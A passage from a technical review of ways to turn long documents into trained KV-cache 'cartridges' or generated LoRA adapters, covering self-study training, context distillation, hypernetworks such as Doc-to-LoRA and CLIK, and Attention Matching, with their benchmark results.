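|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Records of ten fictional patients, over 100,000 tokens | Llama-3.2-3B | Correct choices among five options |
| QASPER | 16 research papers, joined into one text | Llama-3.2-3B | Probability the model gives to reference answers |
| MTOB | A textbook of the Kalamang language, 484,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Overlap of translations with reference translations (chrF, out of 100) |

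The savings behind this average differ widely between benchmarks. While matching the quality of the full prompt, cartridges used up to 10 times less memory on LongHealth and up to 100 times less on QASPER. (In a blog post, the same researchers put the LongHealth figure at 13.8.) One reason may be that QASPER asks mostly for simple facts, while LongHealth often requires comparing details across a patient's record. The QASPER score is also more lenient, since a model can assign a fairly high probability to the reference answer and still generate a different one.

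Accuracy fell gradually as cartridges got smaller. On LongHealth, a 0.96 GB cartridge scored 55.1%, slightly more than putting the full text in the prompt, and a 52 MB cartridge scored 47.7%. DuoAttention, a method that shortens the cache without training a new one for each document, scored 43.0% with 6.77 GB. GPT-4o summaries and truncated prompts also lost quality at compression ratios as low as 2.

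A trained cache increases throughput because it is smaller. On one H100 processor, Llama-3.1-8B can generate about 10,000 tokens per second when each user has 1,024 tokens of context, but only about 130 when each has 128,000. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured this with caches of random numbers already loaded into the processor's memory, because the contents don't affect the speed. The 26.4-fold gain therefore applies to a server whose users all have different long documents. It excludes the time to train a cartridge or fetch it from disk.

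Kalamang has almost no presence on the web, so in the Kalamang test the model has to learn the language from a textbook. The book is nearly four times longer than the 128,000 tokens that Llama-3.1-8B can process at once, but self-study uses short excerpts, so the model never needs the whole book in its prompt. A 0.54 GB cartridge with about 4,100 entries scored 36.1, which was 11 points higher than the model scored with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters and a context window long enough for the entire textbook, scored 36.3.

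However, the cartridge only did as well as the same 8B model with a 60,000-token version of the book in its prompt. The benchmark's creators had made that version by removing everything irrelevant to translation, and training on the entire book made this work unnecessary.

Other groups have since confirmed that cartridges work well on questions about their documents. Researchers at Apple, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, tested them on newer Qwen and Gemma models with the same three benchmarks and a collection of stories. Cartridges retained much more of the document than five methods that delete cache entries, and their lead was largest at the highest compression. (The same researchers also found that cartridges do more damage to answers on unrelated subjects.)

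This is less certain to hold for an annual report. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that cartridges matched the full text on AMD's filing, but they again scored the probability of reference answers. Hardalov and colleagues checked whether models calculated correctly from company reports with tables, always loading the right cartridge. Qwen3-8B got 66.8% right with the text in the prompt, 62.7% at a compression ratio of 2 and only 45.0% at a ratio of 20. On IBM's technical support notes, accuracy didn't drop even at a ratio of 100. The company-report excerpts were about 1,000 tokens long, so a ratio of 20 left only about 50 cache entries for each, and a long filing with more repetition may compress better. An analyst who needs exact figures should still use a much larger cartridge than the headline results would lead one to expect.

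### What the keys and values hold

Diaz found that training a cartridge mostly changes its values. He repeated the LongHealth training with Llama-3.2-3B and a cartridge of 2,048 entries, saved a copy every 96 steps and measured how far the vectors had turned between copies. The values often turned ten times as far as the keys, and they were still turning late in training. His explanation is that the keys route each query to the right entries, while the values hold the compressed content. A cache taken from real text already has usable routing, but training that starts from random vectors has to create the routing and the content together, which would explain why random initialization does so badly.

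If this is right, the keys of one cartridge should work in another. Diaz trained one cartridge on the patient records and another on a different text, starting both from the same Wikipedia article. He then combined the values from the patient records with the other cartridge's keys and asked 200 questions about the patients:

| Model | Correct with its own keys | Correct with the other cartridge's keys | Correct both times |
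|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 68 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 57 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 57 | 40 |

The totals fell by 3 to 14 questions. Diaz regards this as a mild loss, and the models still did better than without any cartridge. But the last column makes the result look weaker. Of the 76 questions Llama-3.1-8B originally answered correctly, it got only 34 right with the other keys, along with 34 different ones. If the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, about 26 would have overlapped by chance. Guessing would give 40 correct answers out of 200, so none of these cartridges had learned the records very well. Diaz acknowledges that he trained most of them for only a quarter to a sixth as many steps as the best original ones.

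Values therefore seem to change more than keys, but it is much less certain that keys are interchangeable. The measure of how far a vector turns also ignores its length, and a longer key can raise an entry's mass without changing direction. If fully shared keys did work, an operator could store one set of keys for all documents and separate values for each, which would almost halve the storage. Diaz proposes training with frozen keys as a next step.

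### What a trained prefix can express

Gupta and colleagues compared prefixes and LoRA mathematically by asking which outputs each can produce in a single attention layer. Without a module, the output is an average of the tokens' values, so it can only point in directions that those values span. A module can add new directions. For a prompt whose token vectors have *t* independent directions, the limits are

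$$\text{LoRA: }\min(t,r,\nu),\qquad \text{prefix: }\min(p,\nu)$$

where *r* is the adapter's rank and ν is the number of directions that the prompt's own values leave unused. LoRA acts on the tokens' vectors, so it can't add more independent directions than they supply. A prefix brings its own values and depends only on its length.

For example, with a 20-token question, a rank-16 adapter can add at most 16 directions to a head, and a rank-1,000 adapter at most 20. Values in Llama-3.1-8B have 128 numbers per head, so at least 108 directions are unused, and a cartridge of 2,048 entries can reach all of them. By the same theorem, however, a rank-64 adapter can add more directions than a 16-entry prefix when the prompt is long and varied.

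The prefixes that Gupta and colleagues trained used this freedom. Typically, 70–90% of the strength of their values lay outside the directions the base model mainly uses, which fits Diaz's finding that the values change most. But the theorem covers only adapters on the attention matrices, and LoRA stores facts best in the MLP. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find a good solution or how many facts a module can hold.

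### Skills as well as facts

*ReasonCACHE* is mainly about skills, and uses ordinary prefix-tuning on worked solutions instead of a document. With a prefix trained on mathematics problems, a Llama 2 model scored 44.8 points higher on GSM8K than with the best set of worked examples in its prompt, and used 90% less computation per answer. The prefix needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% on the same test.

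Gupta and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on long chains of reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the prefix scored 41.9%, beating both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its answers were 34% shorter than those of the fully fine-tuned model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the prefix did not improve on the untrained model's 13%, while training the weights reduced the score to about 10%. The researchers suspect that their training examples, limited to 4,096 tokens, were too short for such problems.

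The comparison with LoRA is weaker evidence for prefixes than it looks, because the adapters covered only the key and value matrices, not the MLP. A fair test would adapt all seven matrices.

It is also unclear how much of the reasoning was new to the models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes prefix-tuning as strongest with little data, when it guides the model towards a mix of tasks learned in its original training. School mathematics would fit that description, as it did when Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers. The Kalamang cartridge is better evidence that a trained cache can carry a new skill, because translation requires grammar as well as vocabulary, and the model can't have known much of either beforehand.

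## Turning a document into training data

The simplest way to train a module is to have it predict the document token by token. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the cartridge this way that could recite AMD's annual report but did badly on other questions about it. The cartridge used 107 times less memory than the full KV cache, so it held fewer than 1,000 entries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the questions with the whole report in its prompt. They ranged from single facts to comparisons of two unrelated sections.

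A likely reason is that this training fits the cartridge's keys to the queries that the report's own sentences produce, while an analyst's question produces different ones. The report also states most facts only once, so further passes repeat the same wording. This explanation is consistent with Jang and colleagues' finding that a model could give invented capitals in one sentence form but not in another.

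LoRA adapters have the same problem. In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter per document and tested it on QuALITY. This benchmark has four-way multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens, so guessing gives 25%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8% without an adapter and 27.0% with one trained on the raw text.

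### Self-study, step by step

Self-study replaces the raw text with conversations about it, which the base model writes itself:

1. The software takes a random chunk of the document, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long (8,192 for AMD's report).
2. It picks one of five types of seed prompt at random. These ask for a question, a summary, a practical use of the information, a creative task, or a request to put facts into a format such as a table of names and values. None of them mentions the document's subject.
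3. Two copies of the base model converse with the chunk in their prompts. Copy A also has the seed prompt and writes the user's message. Copy B answers without having seen the seed prompt. They could continue for many turns, but the published cartridges used one message and one reply.
4. The software records which next tokens the model considered most likely at each position, and with what probabilities.
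5. Training takes the chunk away, attaches the cartridge and uses the recorded probabilities as its target.

As an invented example, suppose the chunk is the page on AMD's 2022 results and the seed prompt asks for a question. Copy A might write, "By what percentage did AMD's net revenue grow in 2022?" Copy B might reply, "AMD's net revenue grew 44%, from $16.4 billion in 2021 to $23.6 billion in 2022." The question names the company and the year because the seed prompts ask for such details. Without them, a reader who no longer had the chunk couldn't tell which company or year the question was about.

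The last step is context distillation. The model with the chunk in its prompt is the teacher, and the same model with the cartridge is the student. Training looks for the cartridge *Z* that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,\tilde c)}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(\cdot\mid\tilde c, x_{<i})\,\|\,F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{w}p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here *x* is a conversation, $\tilde c$ its chunk and $x_{<i}$ the part of the conversation before token *i*. *F* gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $F_Z$ the student's. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows quickly when the student assigns low probability to a token that has high probability under the teacher.

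Most of the training signal comes from the tokens that depend on the document. Just before "44" in the reply, the teacher, which has the figure in its context, might give that token a probability of 0.9, while an untrained student might give it 0.1. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Once the student gives "44" a probability of 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. At the word "revenue", which follows from the question, the teacher and student already give similar probabilities, so the divergence is close to zero.

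Chunking allowed training on the whole Kalamang textbook, but it limits the teacher to part of a document at a time. For AMD's report, that part is at most about a twelfth, so no training conversation can compare figures from opposite ends of the report. The model must work out such comparisons from what the cartridge holds about each part.

### What the prompts and the probabilities contribute

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested two parts of the recipe separately. They compared the five types of seed prompt with a single general one, and distillation with ordinary next-token training on the same conversations:

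| Change to the recipe | Kalamang translation (MTOB, chrF) | Patient records (LongHealth) |
|---|---|---|
| One seed prompt → five types | 24.1 → 32.0 | 43.6% → 48.4% |
| Next-token training → distillation | 24.9 → 33.5 | 47.6% → 51.3% |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for some of these runs, including 45.8% → 51.3% for the seed prompts on LongHealth.)

Varied prompts made no difference on QASPER's simpler questions. An analyst who only looks up single figures might not need them either.

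Distillation helped on all three benchmarks. Next-token training treats the word copy B wrote as the only correct one, even where the teacher gave several words a high probability. The recorded probabilities also include the alternatives, so the student learns more from each token. The researchers say next-token training might catch up with enough computation, since quality was still rising in their runs.

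Self-study requires a lot of text. Laguna and colleagues generated between 131,000 and 640,000 question-answer pairs per benchmark and sometimes mixed in unrelated data to protect other answers. But when *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 700 million generated tokens about the QuALITY texts, the gains levelled off for both generated questions and generated documents, even when a stronger model wrote them.

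Elaborate ways of generating the text may not be worth the trouble. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated text on a large scale from a small set of carefully written prompts and outperformed several more complex methods. Methods that improved the generator with reinforcement learning did well with little data, but their output became repetitive as they generated more.

### Who should write the answers

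In self-study, the teacher writes the text, and training compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's on that text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead has the student write an answer without the document, then compares the two models' probabilities at each token of that answer. It also swaps the two sides of the KL divergence, which gives the reverse KL. The advantage is that the student trains on the kind of text it will produce in use, including its own mistakes.

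Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) report in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* that this works poorly for new facts. They gave the teacher a list of 64 names with random codes and trained a student to recall the codes from its weights. In the easiest setting they show, ordinary KL training reached its ceiling within 100 steps, while reverse KL training was still improving after 400.

This happens because the reverse KL gradient for raising a token's probability is multiplied by the probability the student already gives that token. A figure the student has never seen has a probability near zero, so training does almost nothing to raise it.

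Letting the student write the training text causes a separate problem. If the answer is "23.6" and the student starts with "18", the rest of that text only trains it to continue from "18". It gets no training on the rest of the correct figure until it gets the beginning right. With ordinary KL, recall of codes longer than a few dozen tokens collapsed when the student wrote the text, but stayed near the ceiling when training supplied the correct code.

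Cho and colleagues found the same ranking on real documents. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on research papers from QASPER, scoring its answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with reference answers. The model scored 0.148 before training and 0.764 with the paper in its prompt. Training on teacher-written text with ordinary KL raised the score from 0.148 to 0.442, while student-written text with reverse KL raised it to 0.390. Their own method, which uses student-written text but brings in the teacher's choices and ordinary KL wherever the student and teacher disagree strongly, reached 0.558.

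A simpler change gives much of that improvement. When the teacher wrote new answers throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set, the ordinary method's score rose from 0.442 to 0.515. The cartridges of Eyuboglu and colleagues already had this benefit because their training used each conversation only once.

### The same lesson for adapters

Caccia and colleagues call their adapters knowledge modules. Each has rank 16 and covers every linear layer of the base model. Their loss, deep context distillation, adds a second term to the KL divergence:

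$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})+\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{teacher}}-h_l^{\text{student}}\rVert_1}{\lVert h_l^{\text{teacher}}\rVert_1}$$

where $h_l$ stands for the vectors that come out of layer *l*. The second term adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's vectors and divides them by the size of the teacher's. It tells the adapter in each layer directly how far off its output is, whereas the KL term only judges the end result.

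With both terms, the 3-billion-parameter model Phi-3 scored 23.1 out of 100 on NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about whole books and film scripts. It scored 21.7 with the KL term alone and 18.8 with the layer term alone, so the KL term accounts for most of the performance.

The researchers also compared training texts. For QuALITY they used summaries and question-answer pairs from GPT-4o, along with EntiGraph data, an existing collection of texts on how the people, places and things in each document are related. Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows, with no document in its prompt:

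| Training text | Next-token training | Deep context distillation |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 27.0% | 31.1% |
| Summaries | 32.1% | 38.3% |
| Question-answer pairs | 33.1% | 39.2% |
| EntiGraph | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| All three generated types | 36.6% | 40.0% |

Better text and distillation both help, but distillation adds less when the text is better. Its advantage shrank from about 6 points with summaries to 3.4 with all three types of text. More text of the same type also helped. On NarrativeQA, going from 2 to 16 summaries per chunk raised Phi-3's score from 20.4 to 24.4, but 8 summaries with question-answer pairs scored 26.3.

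A score of 40% understates what these adapters hold, evidently because the model cannot use some of the stored facts in a multiple-choice test. Caccia and colleagues trained another adapter, the knowledge extractor, on QuALITY questions about other texts. Alone, it scored 39.3% with no knowledge of the test documents, presumably because it had learned how such questions work. Combined with a knowledge module trained on the model's own summaries and questions, it scored 59.1%.

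That is more than the 46.0% the researchers report for the full text in the prompt, but the comparison is too favourable, because Back and colleagues got 70.2% from the same model with the full text.

Back and colleagues studied the choice of training text in more detail, using adapters without distillation. Their PaperQA benchmark consists of the introductions to 15 recent research papers, with 30 questions on each. A third of the questions ask for facts, a third for relationships such as cause and effect, and a third for the structure of the argument. GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts and also graded the answers from 0 to 10:

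| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.19 | 4.59 | 947 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 5.89 | 5.41 | 1,401 |
| Original + 40 pairs | 6.30 | 5.37 | 1,841 |
| 8 summaries + 40 pairs | 6.38 | 5.66 | 2,995 |
| 4 rewrites + 40 pairs | 6.65 | 5.43 | 3,004 |
| All of these | 6.82 | 5.61 | 4,088 |

The question-answer pairs are only 1.5 times as long as the original, yet training on them nearly doubled Llama's score. Longer training doesn't explain this, since every adapter trained for 1,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the test, which also consists of questions and answers. Adding other formats raised Llama's score further but made little difference to Qwen's.

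The choice of model to generate the questions also matters. With 20 pairs per text, adapters trained on GPT-4.1's questions beat those trained on questions from the local 8B models, which did not reliably produce 40 pairs. Measures of word overlap ranked the methods similarly to the judge model, which might score answers higher when they resemble its own writing.

With Qwen3 models as the base, scores rose clearly from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and again from 8 to 14 billion, but changed little in between. For someone choosing between a 2B and an 8B model, better training text may be a cheaper way to raise scores than the larger model.

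The evidence for generated text is stronger than the evidence for distillation. Back and colleagues tested deep context distillation on QuALITY with Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored 30.2%, against 42.4% for their own adapter without distillation. On NarrativeQA, deep context distillation scored 2 points higher than their adapter. They may have tuned it poorly, since Caccia and colleagues reported 39.0% for the method on QuALITY with the same model.

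Cho and colleagues also found that neither next-token training nor distillation was consistently better when they trained on a fixed set of teacher-written answers. On QASPER, next-token training scored higher than distillation with Llama (0.485 against 0.442) but lower with Qwen3-8B (0.373 against 0.409).

### Facts that the conversations miss

A module can hold only what its training text mentions. Hardalov and colleagues examined the self-study conversations for nine excerpts from company reports and found that they mostly covered the prose and neglected the tables. For the Lockheed Martin excerpt, 80 of 92 conversations included a $264 million fall in operating profit mentioned in the prose, but only 3–5% included the 2014 to 2016 net sales from a table. The model gave wrong answers to all four test questions that needed these sales figures.

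The conversations also contained many numbers that the documents did not. Of 688 different numbers, 41% came from the documents, 37% were results of calculations, 13% were rounded or reformatted, and 9% were made up. Of 15 questions the model answered correctly, 13 relied on numbers that each appeared in at least a quarter of the conversations. But 6 of the 13 questions it got wrong did too, so frequent mention seems necessary but not sufficient.

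Hardalov and colleagues identified two further weaknesses of self-study. It samples all documents in a collection equally often, so long ones get too few conversations for the number of facts they contain. It is also slow, because each call to the model produces only one question.

Their fixes change how the questions are written but not the distillation. A larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, reads the document and writes 20 questions per call, with instructions to cover a different fact in each. This makes generation up to 20 times cheaper. The base model still writes the answers, so the recorded probabilities still come from it. The software also samples documents in proportion to their length, so a 100,000-token annual report gets ten times as many conversations as a 10,000-token contract.

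They tested the repairs on ten company-report excerpts with a 512-entry cartridge for each:

| Training data | Correct calculations |
|---|---|
| Original self-study | 55.9% |
| Larger question writer, 20 questions per call | 62.7% |
| The same, sampled in proportion to length | 64.7% |
| Full text in the prompt, no cartridge | 66.8% |

The repairs closed most of the gap to the full text, though only for ten short documents and at a compression ratio of about 2. The biggest gain came from a step that changed both the question writer and the number of questions per call, so the test doesn't show which change mattered more.

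*AFCS* (2026) found similar omissions in text generated for training whole models. Entries in lists and tables, minor names and exact dates were the most likely to be left out. Its remedy is to extract individual facts from the source, check them against the source and then generate text about each one. This should suit an annual report. An operator could also count how often each figure from the report's tables appears in the conversations before paying for training.

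Better coverage would not prevent every error that Hardalov and colleagues observed. In one case, the model had to calculate the difference between the shareholder returns of the delivery company UPS and the Dow Jones transportation index. It recalled the UPS figure correctly but subtracted the S&P 500's value instead of the transportation index's. Both index values had appeared in 69% of the conversations, so the cartridge had stored the numbers without linking them firmly enough to their names.

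## Faster ways to make a module from a document

Self-study has to start from scratch for every document. Zweiger and colleagues say that making a single cartridge often takes several GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor). That may be acceptable for an annual report that analysts will consult all year, but not for a contract that someone needs to ask about right away.

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of a module for another network, can turn a document into a LoRA adapter in under a second. Other methods calculate a short KV cache directly from the document's full one.

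### Doc-to-LoRA

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork to imitate context distillation. The frozen base model first processes the document, producing a vector for every token at every layer. The hypernetwork then uses the vectors that enter each layer to produce that layer's adapter.

The hypernetwork uses *r* learned query vectors. Each one takes a weighted average of all the document's tokens, much as an attention head does. After eight rounds of this, an output step turns each of the *r* results into one row of *A* and the matching column of *B*. There are always *r* results, so the adapter has the same shape whatever the length of the text. Researchers call this design a Perceiver. In the main experiments, the base model was Gemma-2-2B and the hypernetwork had 309 million parameters. The adapters had rank 8 and covered only the down matrix of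 each MLP.

Ordinary context distillation looks for the best adapter for one document. Here, training looks for hypernetwork parameters φ that work for documents in general:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c,x,y}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(y\mid c,x)\,\|\,F_{H_\phi(c)}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where *c* is a document, *x* a question about it, *y* the base model's own answer and $H_\phi(c)$ the generated adapter. The training set had about 3.2 million short texts, mostly educational web pages. For each web page, a larger model wrote ten questions.

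The software splits long documents into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens and generates a rank-8 adapter for each. It then stacks the rows of *A* and the columns of *B*, which has the same effect as adding the chunks' corrections. AMD's annual report would need 13 chunks and get an adapter of rank 104, so here the adapter's size does depend on the document's length. For the last fifth of training, the researchers split texts at random into up to eight chunks, so that the hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that work together.

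They tested whether an adapter could recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. A hypernetwork trained on texts of at most 256 tokens made adapters that recalled the number almost perfectly from 40,000 tokens, five times what Gemma-2-2B can process at once. But each adapter only had to store one number, and the test question was always the same one used in training.

A variant of the hypernetwork for Qwen3-4B outputs a KV cache with 20 entries instead of an adapter. Qwen models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position. When the hypernetwork produced keys that were already rotated, accuracy on the hidden-number test began to fall at about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to 8,000 tokens when the base model's code applied the rotation instead. The researchers did not try this variant on real documents.

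### Accuracy against ordinary distillation

Charakorn and colleagues compared the generated adapters with rank-8 adapters that they trained separately for each document. The scores measure word overlap with reference answers, as a percentage of the score with the text in the prompt:

| Method | SQuAD (short passages) | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time per long document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
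| Doc-to-LoRA | 87% | 86% | 48% | 53% | 0.2 seconds |
| Distillation on generated questions | 65% | 75% | 53% | 48% | 7–8 minutes |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 90% | 104% | 95% | 40 seconds |

No one could use the last method in practice, because it needs the question in advance. But it shows that a rank-8 adapter can hold the answer to a given question, so the losses in the first row probably occur because the hypernetwork has to make the adapter without being given the question.

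The comparison with ordinary distillation favors Doc-to-LoRA because distillation had only 100 generated questions per passage on SQuAD and 25 per long document, far fewer than cartridge training uses. With these small question sets, the hypernetwork beat distillation on three of four benchmarks and took a tiny fraction of the time. Charakorn and colleagues expect that hundreds or thousands of questions would put distillation ahead.

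On short passages, raising the rank to 16 increased the SQuAD score from 81% to 90% on the larger test set. With Mistral-7B as the base model, neither the hypernetwork nor distillation did much better on long documents than the model with no document. The researchers have no explanation for this.

### Letting the layers' adapters depend on one another

Doc-to-LoRA produces each layer's adapter without regard to the others. Two later systems change that.

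Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, add 148 learned "memory tokens" to the end of the document. The base model, fitted with a trained helper adapter, reads the document and the memory tokens together. A small Transformer then lets the memory tokens' vectors exchange information across all layers, so an early layer's adapter can depend on what the model worked out in a late one. The resulting numbers, read off in order, are the entries of *A* and *B*. (The 148 vectors of 4,096 numbers in each layer exactly fill a rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices of Qwen3-8B.)

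SHINE is also trained differently. It first trains on 6 billion tokens of text, learning to generate adapters that let the model reproduce a text or complete one whose last 10–30% is missing. It then trains on questions and answers.

On web passages with 15 questions each, SHINE generated an adapter in 0.3 seconds and scored 55.6. The model scored 33.0 with an ordinary adapter trained for half a minute and 69.4 with the passage in its prompt. The gap between SHINE and prompting is much larger for longer texts. On SQuAD texts lengthened to about 2,000 tokens with other passages, SHINE scored 37.5, against 84.9 with the text in the prompt. A version that processes long documents chunk by chunk scored 20.1 on QASPER, compared with 14.0 for no document and 42.4 for the full text.

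CLIK, the system presented in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), generates all parts of the adapter together. It divides the adapter into small blocks of weights and refines them over 12 rounds. In each round, the blocks exchange information within and across layers, and all of them attend to the document. Removing both kinds of exchange lowered the average score over six sets of questions from 30.0 to 11.4.

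The researchers also retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE on the same texts as CLIK, with Qwen3-4B as the base model and adapters of equal size:

| Method | Average score (F1) | Correct on both versions of an edited passage | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 16.8 | 0% | – |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 13.6 | 22.8% | 13,000 |
| SHINE | 21.2 | 34.9% | 13,600 |
| CLIK | 30.0 | 56.3% | 39,100 |
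| Text in the prompt | 50.4 | 88.6% | – |

Doc-to-LoRA's average is lower than the score with no document because F1 penalises long answers. On SQuAD, its answers contained 79% of the reference words, nearly as many as CLIK's 82%, but surrounded them with other text. The original Doc-to-LoRA was trained on questions that asked for brief answers, and the retrained version was not, which probably explains much of the difference.

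The edited passages are a better test of stored knowledge. Zhong and colleagues made two copies of a passage that differed in one invented name or date, generated an adapter from each copy and asked both adapters the same question. Annual reports from successive years differ in much the same way as these copies. CLIK clearly beat the other two systems on this test, but it still got at least one of the two answers wrong 44% of the time.

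CLIK's adapters were similar for all documents except in the down matrices, so the researchers trained a version that generates only the *B* matrix for each down matrix and shares everything else across documents. This version stores 2.8 MiB per document instead of 40.5 MiB and still averages 26.4. Training it took 10,300 GPU-hours, the least of any generator in the comparison.

### Calculating a short cache with Attention Matching

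Attention Matching, a method by Zweiger and colleagues, computes a short cache from the document's full cache without gradient training. For each key-value head, the short cache gives nearly the same weighted average of values and the same attention mass as the full one.

No short cache can do this for every possible query, so the software first collects reference queries, examples of the queries the cache will have to handle. It gives the model the document, then an instruction to repeat it, then the document again, and records the queries from the second copy. It can also add queries from a few self-study conversations, for a total of up to 50,000 per key-value head.

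The software then chooses which of the document's keys to keep. The quick way is to keep those that receive the most attention from the reference queries. A slower search gives better results by adding one key at a time, always the one that best fills the remaining gap in attention mass.

To make up the missing attention mass, the software gives each kept key a weight $w_j$, the number of original keys it counts as. If $m_i$ is the full document's mass for reference query $q_i$, the weights come from

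$$\min_{w\ge 0}\sum_i\Big(\sum_j w_j\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)-m_i\Big)^2$$

The software then adds a bias of $\ln w_j$ to each key's match score. Finally, the software replaces the values. With $x_{ij}$ for the share of attention that query *i* now gives to key *j*, and $y_i$ for the output of the full cache, it solves

$$\min_{v}\sum_i\Big\lVert\sum_j x_{ij}v_j-y_i\Big\rVert^2$$

Both are least-squares problems, which standard routines solve quickly.

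For example, suppose the software keeps two keys and has two reference queries. The first query produces exponentials of 2 and 1 for these keys, and the full document's mass for that query is 12. The second produces 1 and 2, and the mass is 9. The weights must satisfy $2w_1+w_2=12$ and $w_1+2w_2=9$, so the first key counts as 5 keys and the second as 2. The first query then divides its attention 10 to 2, and the second 5 to 4. If the values are single numbers and the full cache returned 6.5 and 4, the new values must be 8 and −1. With thousands of queries, no exact solution exists, so the method finds the approximate solution with the smallest squared error.

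Shortening one layer's cache changes the queries in later layers, so the better variants work through the layers in order and collect fresh queries for each. They also give some heads many more cache entries than others, based on measurements that an operator makes once per base model. Removing this uneven split did more harm than removing any other part of the method.

For a 12-billion-parameter model and 60,000 tokens of patient records, the steps add up to about 15 seconds in the fastest variant and about 12 minutes in the most thorough. Solving for the weights and values takes only 4 seconds, and the rest of the time is spent collecting queries and choosing keys.

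On QASPER, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.456 with the full cache, 0.436 at a compression ratio of 20 and 0.387 at a ratio of 50. With the smaller Qwen3-4B at a ratio of 50, Attention Matching scored 0.373, while deleting entries without adjusting the rest scored 0.243 or less. At the same ratio on QuALITY, Attention Matching was more accurate than cartridges and about a hundred times faster, although longer training might have improved the cartridges. At a ratio of 100, cartridges did better on LongHealth's dense patient records. Zweiger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training can create keys that were not in the document's original cache.

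Some serving software doesn't support the biases. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys Makes Compacted KV Caches Run on Standard Kernels* (2026) proposes building them into the keys instead. It limits each bias to between −3 and 3, so one key can count as at most about 20 keys.

### A trained compressor for caches

*Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) also removes the fitting for each document. It trains a small Perceiver for each layer of the base model. Each Perceiver takes in its layer's full cache, with the rotation of the keys undone, and outputs a short cache in a single pass. Each new entry can blend information from anywhere in the document, and the cache needs no biases. The compressor that produces 128 entries for Qwen3-4B has about 50 million parameters, roughly 1% of the base model's size.

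As before, training minimises the KL divergence between the model's answers with the full cache and its answers with the short one. The multiple-choice questions covered financial filings, novels, legal documents and code, so an annual report would be similar to the material covered.

In a test of summarising lawsuits, Still kept 95% of the benefit of having the full text when the text was 8,000 tokens long and 59% when it was 128,000. Attention Matching kept 88% and 50%, but the researchers used one of its quicker variants. With 256,000 tokens of text and a compression ratio of 100, a model using Still answered 41% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% with the full text and 22% with no text.

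O'Neill and colleagues caution that these results do not establish exact recall. The compressor can also fail badly outside its training range. When compressing text piece by piece as it arrived, a version trained on 8,000 tokens scored 51.0% at 32,000 tokens but 1.5% at 128,000, which is far below the score with no text.

### What the speed costs

A generator needs most of its compute for training, before it processes its first document. Doc-to-LoRA's training took five days on eight H200 processors, or 960 GPU-hours. At several GPU-hours per cartridge, the same compute would train a few hundred cartridges, and CLIK's 39,100 GPU-hours would train roughly ten thousand. These comparisons are rough because the base models differ. A new base model also needs a new generator. Training a generator makes most sense for a service that handles many documents, each for a short time. Attention Matching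 needs almost no preparation, so it can be used with a new model immediately.

For AMD's annual report, a cartridge or Attention Matching looks like the better choice. Except for SHINE's chunk-by-chunk version, the adapter generators were trained on texts of about 2,300 tokens or less, far shorter than the report, and they lose a good deal of detail even on short texts. As a compromise, Charakorn and colleagues suggest starting from a generated adapter and improving it with ordinary distillation, but they have not tested this.

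### Reading a generated adapter

Attaching a generated adapter to the base model and asking questions can reveal what the adapter holds. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) did this with Doc-to-LoRA adapters made from the titles and abstracts of physics papers. They averaged the adapters of all papers in a field and asked the model to name the field in two or three words. Over 28 fields and subfields, the word overlap with the official names averaged 0.64 out of 1, higher than for five other methods. A panel of five language models accepted 73% of the names, but none of the names produced from randomly mixed papers.

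Mixtures of a paper on how neural networks learn from examples and another on quantum error correction also gave readable results. With slightly more weight on the first, the model wrote an abstract about training a quantum neural network to learn quantum gates.

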